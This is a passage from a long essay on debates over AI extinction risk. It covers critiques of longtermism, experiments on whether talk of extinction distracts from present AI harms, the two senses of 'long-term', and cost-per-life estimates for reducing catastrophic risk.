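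In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary concentrates on institutions. She reports that FTX's charitable fund, which MacAskill advised, had committed $14 million to his Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advises. The fund had committed about $7 million more to fellowships, prizes and similar projects at these and other groups he was affiliated with. In her view, longtermism attracts rich donors because it does not challenge the economic arrangements that made them rich.

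Crary's example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill treat AI as more urgent because it is more likely to kill everyone, yet Ord accepts that environmental damage could lead to extinction indirectly, by causing political instability. Crary doesn't see why an indirect route should make the environment less pressing. She suspects that rogue AI ranks higher because it looks like a problem longtermists can address with the tools they have. Shorter forecasts don't rebut her argument, because it doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive.

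Loi and colleagues also cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The placement shows that the funder had access, but not that Katz changed any decision. They observe that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to worry about, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. That may be true of money spent on alignment research, but a moratorium on training new models would hurt the companies immediately.

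In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that descendants of humanity should spread through space. Republicans and Democrats similarly share a belief in elections, which a medieval peasant would notice. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone in this conversation as if they held the same beliefs, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

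Brennan also denies that these people give up present welfare for a tiny chance of paradise. They generally expect advanced AI well before 2100, and nobody rebuilds their life around a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will arrive in the next two centuries. Open Philanthropy also funds charities that help people now. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, because whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction in 30 years. Brennan points out that Torres even supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

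This is a good reply to the claim that concern about AI must come from a strange philosophy. It deals much less with the history of eugenics or who has power over AI, partly because Brennan mostly answers Torres's essays. The "longtermist" label also describes only part of what the Future of Life Institute does. *Our Position on AI* (2024) lists concentration of power among the large-scale risks the institute opposes, as Gebru and colleagues had done in their statement, though a suspicious reader might call its inclusion rebranding too.

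An advocate's funding can't make a forecast false, but it matters more when the forecast rests on weaker evidence, such as private judgement. Anyone can inspect Cotra's assumptions without knowing who paid her, while readers of an estimate like Hubinger's have to decide how far to trust him and the people around him.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. It argued that the doomsday story encouraged countries to race to develop AI and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Torres told AFP that human extinction is "so much more sensational and captivating" than Kenyan workers earning $1.32 an hour. Loi and colleagues think longtermist reasoning inherently sets work on future risks against work on present harms. The two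 could in principle help each other, they write, but not while one side's method guarantees that extinction outweighs everything else. However, people can fear extinction simply because they want to live, without relying on that method.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Risto Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into separate causal claims and found most of them unsupported. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the team had a stake in the question. They noted that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the growth. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. This also counts against Marcus's claim that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone predicts the end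 of the world.

On politics, Swoboda and colleagues pointed to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These cases show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, though we can't tell from them how much more politicians would have done without that talk.

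The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

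In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened, though not every experiment included every question.

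The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group, with P-values adjusted for multiple tests in brackets. A P-value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

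| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

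Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that just missed significance. The larger third study found a small change in the opposite direction, and the simple average of the two is a fall of only about 0.15 points. Participants in every group of the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

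Some safety advocates thought this settled the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

Her caution is right, because the experiments measured how people felt just after reading five headlines. Participants could rate every danger highly, but newspapers and parliamentary committees have limited space and time and must choose among them. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes by impact, which is closer to this kind of choice, but Hoes and Gilardi used the separate ratings for their main test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how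 people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Their argument is only about attention, so it could be correct even if AGI were five years away.

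Torres's premise that extinction is the more captivating subject also looks doubtful. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Extinction can attract an audience, as Coxon's post did, but that audience may not do much about it. This is awkward for critics who fear that the subject crowds out everything else, and at least as awkward for Nanda and Zabel, who had hoped that a blunt warning of death would recruit people better than moral philosophy.

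In some cases the two kinds of harm may be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even without AGI. Loi and colleagues describe one route, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries stop cooperating, and nobody can deal with the next global threat. Someone worried about extinction would then have reason to work on present harms. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that some choices between the two remain. A regulator might have to decide whether to prioritise removing bias and toxicity from training data, which would do nothing to prevent extinction on some accounts of how AI could cause it.

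## When the harm comes and why it matters: two meanings of "long-term"

Some of the disagreement among these groups comes from the two senses of "long-term", because people have argued about when a harm would come while their opponents meant why it matters. In August 2022, Eli Lifland wrote that people may take "longtermism" to mean a focus on influencing events far in the future, or a focus on the long-run effects of events that may be quite soon. He thought longtermists cared about the long-run effects, even when the event was an AI takeover only 10 or 20 years away, but that the word more easily brought to mind convoluted schemes to change what happens in a century.

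His distinction makes sense of why longtermists sometimes argue that people should worry less about the climate in 100 years because AGI is coming soon. That argument is consistent with caring about the distant future if they expect the next two decades to decide what that future is like.

The distinction also weakens the standard objection that nobody can predict how today's actions will affect the distant future. Someone trying to prevent a takeover in 2035 is working on events a few years ahead. They still have to believe that the future they save will be good and that the difference they make will last.

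### Dates and reasons

Combining the date of a harm with the reason for minding it gives four cases:

| | It matters mostly for people alive now | It matters mostly for the far future |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm comes soon** | A biased hiring system that rejects qualified applicants today | An AI takeover in 2035, for someone who minds chiefly what it does to all later generations |
| **The harm comes much later** | A burial ground that the sea will cover in 500 years, for living people whose families lie there | Buried nuclear waste that leaks in 10,000 years and poisons whoever lives nearby |

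The bottom-left cell is hard to fill because distant harms mostly fall on people who do not exist yet. The two senses of "long-term" therefore nearly always go together for distant events, and one word can cover both. They diverge only when the event is close. Someone who thought, like Andrew Ng, that superintelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away had little need to separate them. Shorter forecasts moved AI catastrophe into the top row, where people have to explain which column they mean.

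The right-hand column covers a wide range of moral views. People can want nuclear waste buried properly without thinking that future generations are a key priority of our time.

Two people can also put the same event in different cells. A parent who fears for her children would put the 2035 takeover in the top left. In September 2026, Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His warning covers both concerns, because a catastrophe harms the people it strikes, while its irreversibility matters most to those who come later.

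Van der Merwe and Stafforini (2022), in *Future Matters #1*, applied a similar distinction to Alexander's proposal to talk about "existential risk" instead of "longtermism". They pointed out that an existential risk is by definition a risk to humanity's long-term potential, so both terms refer to the far future. "Existential risk" draws attention to the threats, which are disproportionately in the near future, while "longtermism" draws attention to what is at stake, which is mostly in the far future. They acknowledged that Alexander might have meant only the risk of extinction.

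Soon afterwards, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, arguing that the choice between the two terms does not depend on how near the danger is, since longtermists are no less concerned about near-term threats to humanity's potential than anyone else who works on existential risk. The commenter said that people who want to stress that AI may kill their listeners should avoid both terms and say something like "imminent risk of human extinction".

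This is right about the definitions, but Alexander was mainly interested in how listeners react, and many of them hear "existential" as a matter of life and death. It is less clear whether that helps, because in the message tests MacAskill cited in his reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the public responded a fair amount better to "long-term risk" and "global catastrophic risk" than to "existential risk".

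### A near date and a distant measure of loss

A sceptical blog post from September 2026 combines a near date with a very long view of the damage. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, was responding to the warnings from Anthropic employees, and took his title from a phrase of Samuel Marks's. He breaks risk into three parts:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

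The hazard is what might do damage, the exposure is the value of what it could damage, and the vulnerability is how badly the hazard would affect it. For Benthall, the maximum exposure is all human life from some moment in the next decade until the sun burns out.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes, that the population stays at eight billion, and that the sun lasts another five billion years. Then the years of life lost are:

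people now alive: 8 billion × 40 = 3.2 × 10<sup>11</sup>

everyone until the sun burns out: 8 billion × 5 billion = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>

The second figure is 125 million times the first, although the catastrophe happens on the same day. Marks's warning needs only the smaller figure.

Benthall also asks what could be "similarly bad" to human extinction. The answer depends on why extinction matters to the person answering. A longtermist might name a permanent, peaceful dictatorship, but someone who mainly wants to stay alive would much prefer that to dying. Benthall treats domination by AI, which Hinton had warned about on the BBC that morning, as a different risk from extinction.

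Benthall's main complaint is that AI is often not the direct hazard. In one popular scenario, AI makes it cheaper to design a "supervirus", which then kills everyone. He argues that if such a virus is feasible, somebody might invent it a little later without AI, so people who fear it should build public health institutions and hold the creators of such viruses liable.

How much AI adds to the danger again depends on whose lives count. If the catastrophe is coming anyway and AI only brings it forward by a year, people now alive lose a fortieth of the time they had left, but the loss is negligible against a future of five billion years. A longtermist would therefore gain almost nothing from delaying the catastrophe by a year unless somebody used that year to prevent it altogether, which would be the purpose of Benthall's institutions.

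### What a near date does and does not imply

A catastrophe expected soon can still be a longtermist concern, because people may want to prevent it for the sake of generations not yet born. A near date can show that people who aren't longtermists also have a reason to act. Lifland noticed, though, that some people in AI safety felt compelled to insist that "AI safety is not longtermist" because the danger was near. Alexander came close to saying the same when he called AI alignment a "supposedly long-termist cause" and then cited Cotra's dates.

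Etzioni had made the opposite mistake in 2016, when he used a distant date as an argument against Bostrom. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men's real disagreement was about how important it was to work on the risk now and how much that work could achieve.

Critics have also inferred what kind of danger something is from who raised it. Gebru and colleagues called the pause letter's "hypothetical risks" the focus of a "dangerous ideology called longtermism". Longtermists did much to bring these risks to public attention, and their interest may help explain why AI takeover gets more study than other dangers. But we can't infer from their interest when a takeover would happen, or that only distant generations would suffer.

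The label does not even reliably indicate why people work on AI risk. *“Longtermist causes” is a tricky classification* (Lizka, 2023) separates two ways of using it. People may call a project longtermist because its main purpose is to improve the long-run future, or because it belongs to a group of causes longtermists have traditionally supported, such as AI safety and pandemic prevention. As these causes grew, they attracted many people who were not much motivated by the far future. Conversely, research on the moral standing of non-human beings can be deeply longtermist in purpose, but people often don't think of it as a longtermist cause.

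Lizka describes what goes wrong when people guess others' motives from the causes they work on. A funder might put someone in charge of grants for the long-term future because he works on AI safety, when he does that work just because he finds his project interesting or fears a near-term harm. A critic might spend a conversation arguing against longtermism with a biosecurity researcher who is worried about the next pandemic. One reader who worked on pandemic preparedness commented on the post that they had felt uncomfortable about having no settled view on longtermism and were reassured that they could share the goals without the philosophy.

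Lizka also quotes Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy. He gave only a minority of his "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of the ethical views he took seriously, to the argument that the number of future people should determine what to do. He worked on AI because he thought the risks were "imminent and real enough" to compete with other causes even if he valued the future much less.

So a person need not be a longtermist to care about a catastrophe that may come in ten years. Writing in Slow Boring, Yglesias thought that this made the dispute an empirical one. But caring about a danger is different from putting it ahead of other problems. For someone who counts only people now alive, the benefit of a project that makes the catastrophe less likely is roughly:

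expected years of life saved = reduction in probability × people now alive who would still be living then × years each would lose

An earlier date increases the last two quantities. Nearly everyone alive today could expect to see 2035, while most of those who live to see 2100 are children now. But an earlier date does not make the risk easier to reduce, and may make it harder by leaving less time. The calculation also leaves out what the project costs and what else the money could do. A near date therefore supports giving the risk high priority only if people can reduce it by enough, at a low enough cost, to compete with other ways of helping.

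A 2025 forum post, *From an altruistic cause prioritization perspective, existential risk seems to require longtermism*, makes the same distinction. It accepts that people can care about existential risk without longtermism, but argues that effective altruists probably need longtermism, or something like it, to make that risk their top priority, because work against factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term. One reply held that the catastrophe only has to be close enough in time. Closeness alone is not enough, since a disaster that could happen next year may be extremely unlikely, or impossible to prevent.

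Whether the case for preventing a catastrophe needs longtermism also depends on the kind of catastrophe. *X-risk mitigation does actually require longtermism* argues that extinction is the only existential risk that people can readily justify preventing without longtermism. This is too strong, because a worldwide tyranny would also be terrible for the people living under it. But a tyranny is an existential catastrophe only if it lasts forever, and those people would suffer much the same if it lasted 80 years.

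### Capability, certainty and scale

The usual contrast between near-term and long-term AI issues combined four differences of degree, which Prunkl and Whittlestone identified in 2020. Researchers may study current AI systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), and immediate effects on society or much later ones (impacts). They may prefer well-understood problems to speculative ones (certainty), and consider harms of every size or only the largest (extremity).

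Other writers switched between the two meanings without saying so. In a 2017 career guide, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues mainly by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. By that definition, an AI takeover next year would still be a long-term issue.

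Three examples show how the four dimensions can come apart:

| | Unfair rejections by a hiring system today | The same system's effect on inequality in 50 years | An AI takeover in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Current | Current | Much more advanced |
| **Impacts** | Immediate | Distant | Starting soon, possibly permanent |
| **Certainty** | Fairly well understood | Speculative | Speculative |
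| **Extremity** | Moderate | Possibly large | Extreme |

Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting cases like the middle one. Injustices caused by existing algorithms might have irreversible effects on inequality, and products that rely on large amounts of data might permanently change what people expect of privacy. Such questions didn't fit obviously into either camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone drew a chart with capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other, and put the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI looked mostly at the long-run effects of systems at every level of capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work among the medium- to long-term effects of fairly near-term systems, because others had paid these less attention.

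They thought much of the hostility between the camps came from a tension between certainty and extremity, since the largest possible harms tend to be the least understood. They found moral disagreements beneath this tension, such as whether people owe more to those alive today or to the worst off. The question of why a harm matters, which separates the two columns of the grid, is another moral disagreement, but none of their four dimensions captures it directly.

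Prunkl and Whittlestone listed several reasons for working on present-day AI: wanting to help people alive now, believing that advanced AI is very far off or hard to predict, and believing that today's problems are as serious as any to come. Shorter forecasts weaken only the belief that advanced AI is very far off. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might still work on fairness even if she expected AGI in five years.

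Critics also still use "long-term" for dangers that many developers now expect soon. AlgorithmWatch says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously, but it contrasts AGI with the "real, current, and immediate challenges" it concentrates on. This contrast is about both timing ("immediate") and certainty ("real"). Gebru and colleagues also drew a contrast about certainty, between "hypothetical risks" and "actual harms". If an advocate replies that AGI may arrive by 2030, that answers the point about timing, but the critic can still ask for evidence that the danger is real.

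## Does the case for reducing extinction risk depend on future generations?

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander compared work on extinction with ordinary charity. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction saves about 7,000 people now alive, in expectation. GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective and well-tested ways to save lives, recommends charities that could save 7,000 people for about $30 million. So someone who counts only people now alive should prefer those charities unless $30 million can remove more than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

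Alexander thought $30 million could probably reduce extinction risk by much more than one in a million, and that nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities anyway. Lifland disagreed with both points. Paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction is equivalent to paying $3 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. Another forecaster had proposed a fund that would pay up to $1 billion for that, and a threefold difference is well within the error of these estimates. Lifland also thought small probabilities were unavoidable, since a day's work by an average safety researcher presumably changes the risk by a millionth or less.

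Alexander's sum has a general form:

cost per present life = cost of the work ÷ (people now alive × reduction in the probability of extinction)

The population is known and a funder can choose the budget. The difficulty is the reduction in probability, which nobody has measured.

### Two guesses about $100 billion

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) made what he believed was the first estimate of the cost of saving the lives of people alive today by reducing extinction risk. He assumed a population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years, so each person would lose an average of 32.5 years in a sudden extinction. He also assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and supposed that spending $1 billion a year would lower it to 0.99%. After allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, his average estimate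 was $9,200 per year of life saved, or about $300,000 per life. That compares well with health spending in rich countries but badly with the best charities in poor ones.

In *The case for reducing existential risks*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, supposes that $100 billion could lower the risk this century by one percentage point. This would save 100 million of the 10 billion people "alive today", at $1,000 per life. But 10 billion is the population it expects around the middle of the century, so the estimate includes people not yet born. With eight billion people, the cost would be $1,250 per life. Both figures are below the roughly $7,500 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, needed to save a life in 2017.

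These estimates differ by a factor of 300, mostly because Lewis and 80,000 Hours made different assumptions about how much the same spending would reduce risk. Lewis's $1 billion a year adds up to $100 billion over a century, the same total that 80,000 Hours used. He assumed this would reduce risk by 0.01 percentage points, while 80,000 Hours assumed 1 percentage point. Both counted present lives, so the gap doesn't come from how they valued future generations. 80,000 Hours thought Lewis was too pessimistic, but described its own figure as "more of an informed guess" and GiveWell's as far better researched.

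### Lifland's comparison

In August 2022, Lifland compared several kinds of work on the assumption that future people don't matter at all.

| Work | Rough cost per present human life saved |
|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk in general | $125–1,250 |
| Reducing existential risk from AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 (human-life equivalent) |
| Reducing existential risk from biology | $1,000 |
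| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bed nets | $4,500 |

The global health figure is GiveWell's. Lifland divided it by ten to get the animal welfare figure, because someone else had estimated that animal charities might be about ten times as effective as global health charities. That estimate depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, and several readers thought the estimate was far too low. One argued that work against factory farming could plausibly be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk.

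For AI, Lifland used an older estimate that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. The estimate didn't specify for how long, so he assumed 30 years. It was also unclear whether the 1% was a percentage point or a proportion of the risk. He chose the proportion and applied it to Ord's 10%:

$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375

If he had chosen the percentage point, the answer would have been $37.50. The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe kills all eight billion people, but Ord's 10% includes a permanent loss of control that many might survive.

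For biology, he began with a published estimate that $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1%, and with Ord's figure of about 3% for the risk this century:

$250 billion / (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.03) = about $104,000

This is far above $1,000. The original estimate was meant to be conservative, so Lifland thought the true cost might be 10 to 100 times lower. He used the optimistic end of that range, partly because the same work would prevent deaths in smaller pandemics.

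For nuclear war, he assumed a 40% chance over the next century and five billion deaths. He said he was also assuming that the risk was as easy to reduce as biological risk, but he put the cost of a 1% reduction at $25 billion, a tenth of the figure he had started with for biology:

$25 billion / (5 billion × 0.01 × 0.4) = $1,250

So he discounted the cost of the biological work about a hundredfold and the cost of the nuclear work only tenfold. Applying the same discount to both changes the ranking:

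| Discount on the $250 billion | Biology | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| None | $104,000 | $12,500 |
| Tenfold | $10,400 | $1,250 |
| Hundredfold | $1,040 | $125 |

With a hundredfold discount, preventing nuclear war costs a third as much per life saved as AI safety, making it the most cost-effective of the specific causes. With a tenfold discount, reducing biological risk is less cost-effective than bed nets, and with no discount, preventing nuclear war is too.

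Another weakness of the nuclear figures is that Lifland multiplied the chance of *any* nuclear war by the deaths expected from a full-scale one. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite Ord's estimate of about 5% for a full-scale war this century. Using 5% instead of 40% makes each life eight times as expensive to save, or $1,000 with the hundredfold discount, which returns AI to first place. Two reasonable corrections move nuclear war to the top of the list and down again, so the table is not a sound basis for choosing among these risks.

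The top row of the table has even weaker support. It comes from the proposed fund, which aimed to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for each $100 million to $1 billion it spent. One reader objected that this was only what somebody was willing to pay, and that proposing to save lives for $500 each wouldn't show that anyone could do it. The forecaster behind the fund thought the numbers could be roughly right, but said much of his judgement had come from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking. He also accepted a moderate penalty because some projects he favoured, such as refuges, would help civilisation recover without saving most people now alive.

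Taken literally, the table favours AI safety over bed nets by a factor of 12. But Lifland treated the two as roughly equal because he thought such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. He concluded that *strongly* prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of the field, agreed that an advantage of 4 to 20 times wasn't a "slam dunk".

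### Diminishing returns and Alexander's reply

Even if the first AI safety grants saved lives very cheaply, later ones might not. One of Lifland's readers guessed that funders would spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, and that each dollar donated at that stage would achieve 10 to 100 times less than a dollar from the first billion. Saving a life through AI safety work would then cost $3,750 to $37,500, which is at best slightly cheaper than bed nets. Lifland wasn't sure the early opportunities had been so good, because the field had no settled methods and some past efforts might have done harm. Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, thought AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than Lifland had assumed, given what donors could fund.

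Alexander replied that he couldn't see which decision the numbers were supposed to inform. He argued that an ordinary person choosing between preventing the death of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages wouldn't consult a table of costs per life. Effective altruists weren't following such a table either, since they spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI combined. A perfectly consistent philosopher would face many other difficult questions before reaching longtermism. For example, human extinction would also end factory farming, which might make extinction much less bad, or even good, for someone who gives enough weight to animals. Alexander also didn't know whether the numbers meant that all the money should go to AI or only enough to fund the best AI projects, which might already be fully funded.

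Alexander then admitted that his concern rested on the intuition that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". He thereby conceded much of Lifland's point, because the intuition goes beyond the interests of people now alive. Lifland thought it would be more honest to tell people this, especially those being asked to spend a career on the problem. But Alexander's intuition is much weaker than strong longtermism. The reader who raised diminishing returns guessed that existential risk would be the top priority for someone who valued all future generations together at 10 to 100 times the present one. That is a tiny fraction of the weight they would have if every possible life counted equally.

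A small probability shows how much this choice matters. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, writes a dialogue between a utilitarian version of himself and a sceptical one. The utilitarian compares preventing 10,000 early deaths with reducing the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. He expects 10<sup>16</sup> people to live in the future, so the reduction is worth

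10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 100 million lives

If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same reduction is worth 80 lives, and preventing the 10,000 deaths is clearly better. The sceptic answers that nobody benefits from being brought into existence. Karnofsky is torn between the two views. His concern about AI mostly doesn't depend on which is right, but he is less convinced that people should work on extinction risks if those risks are tiny.

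### How much an earlier date adds

Lifland's estimates for AI and biology treat a catastrophe in 90 years as though it would kill everyone alive in 2022. One reader objected that most of those people will have died of other causes by then. Lewis had similarly pointed out that the same billion dollars would protect fewer people now alive if a funder spent it ten years later.

A simple model illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the remaining lifespans of people now alive are spread evenly from 0 to 84 years. The average is 42, close to the 40 that Bostrom got by subtracting the median age of the world's population from life expectancy at birth. If a catastrophe kills everyone in year t, a fraction (84 − t)/84 of today's people will still be alive, and they will lose (84 − t)/2 years each on average. Averaged over everyone alive today, the loss is:

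(84 − t)/84 × (84 − t)/2 = (84 − t)²/168 years

| Years until the catastrophe | Share of today's people still alive | Average loss per person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 42 years |
| 10 | 88% | 33 years |
| 20 | 76% | 24 years |
| 30 | 64% | 17 years |
| 50 | 40% | 7 years |

People now alive would lose nearly five times as many years of life to a catastrophe in 10 years as to one in 50 years. The forecast revisions described earlier had a smaller effect. Cotra's median was about 30 years away in 2020 and about 18 years away in August 2022. For a catastrophe on the median date, that change raises the loss from 17 years per person to 26, an increase of about half.

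To see whether this affects a donor's choice, suppose that a bed net saves a child who would otherwise have lived another 60 years. At $4,500 per life, that is $75 per year of life. The cost of AI safety depends on the date of the catastrophe and on how far Lifland overestimated what the money achieves:

| AI safety work is... | Catastrophe in 10 years | Catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| as effective as Lifland assumed | $12 per year of life | $55 |
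| 5 times less effective | $58 | $273 |
| 100 times less effective | $1,150 | $5,450 |

AI safety beats bed nets at both dates in the top row and loses at both in the bottom row. The forecast date changes the result only in the middle row. Shorter timelines strengthen the case based on present lives, but they raise the stakes only fivefold, which is too little to settle a disagreement about effectiveness that spans a factor of 100. The gain also disappears if the shorter time makes the risk five times as expensive to reduce.

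Some people who reject longtermism will care less about when a catastrophe would happen. Lewis describes a view that counts everyone who will exist regardless of what we do, including people not yet born. On that view, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is wrong because it will kill people, even though none of them is alive now. People who would die in a catastrophe 50 years from now also count in full, so an earlier date adds much less to the case for preventing it. People who hold this view still see no loss if extinction prevents later generations from existing.

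Counting only creatures already alive would also weaken the case for animal charities in Lifland's comparison. Farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, and reforms usually help birds raised later. Someone who ignored those future birds would see almost no value in the reforms, and so would dismiss one of the strongest competitors to AI safety for a reason few people would accept.

The prospect of much longer lives raises the value of bed nets as well as AI safety work. If superintelligence could extend life to 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, each person would lose far more than 42 years in an AI catastrophe. But a child saved by a bed net might also live to benefit from that life extension.

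### What is worth a government's money

Governments already pay far more than $4,500 to save a life. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this to argue that preventing catastrophe needs no unusual philosophy. Some US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one American, which makes the whole population worth about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century is one in six, reducing it by 1% of its size is worth

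$1,300 trillion × 1/6 × 0.01 = about $2.2 trillion

in American lives alone. Shulman thought the reduction would cost much less than that.

Shulman and Thornley give a more careful version, defining a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) gives a 17% chance over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American then has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

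Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. These include prototype vaccines, protective equipment, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, better verification of nuclear agreements, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole set to reduce the risk of global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

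To value that reduction, they use what American officials call the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people will typically pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the value is $7 million. That is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2021. The calculation then has three steps:

330 million Americans × 0.055% lower risk of death = 181,500 lives

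181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> = $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit by 7% a year, as though all of it arrived at the end of the decade. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and their share, $517 billion, is enough on its own to justify the spending. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

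The claim about effectiveness is again the weakest step. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. They call this a low bar and admit they don't have space to defend it fully. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove about 5% of the decade's risk, which seems possible for $400 billion. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points is much more ambitious, since it would remove more than a quarter of the risk.

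Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's plan would also go to pandemic measures. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in their detailed costing. The pandemic measures have a separate justification, because COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. No past AI disaster can support a similar calculation. But the AI spending is small enough that it would need to achieve very little to be justified. At the value Shulman and Thornley put on risk reduction, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by about one in 65,000.

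The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI alone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that in most of his scenarios a country should spend at least 1% of its GDP each year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. In the United States, 1% would be about $280 billion. Jones gives a rough version of the argument in an early draft. Policymakers value an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head.

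How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In his model, if s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

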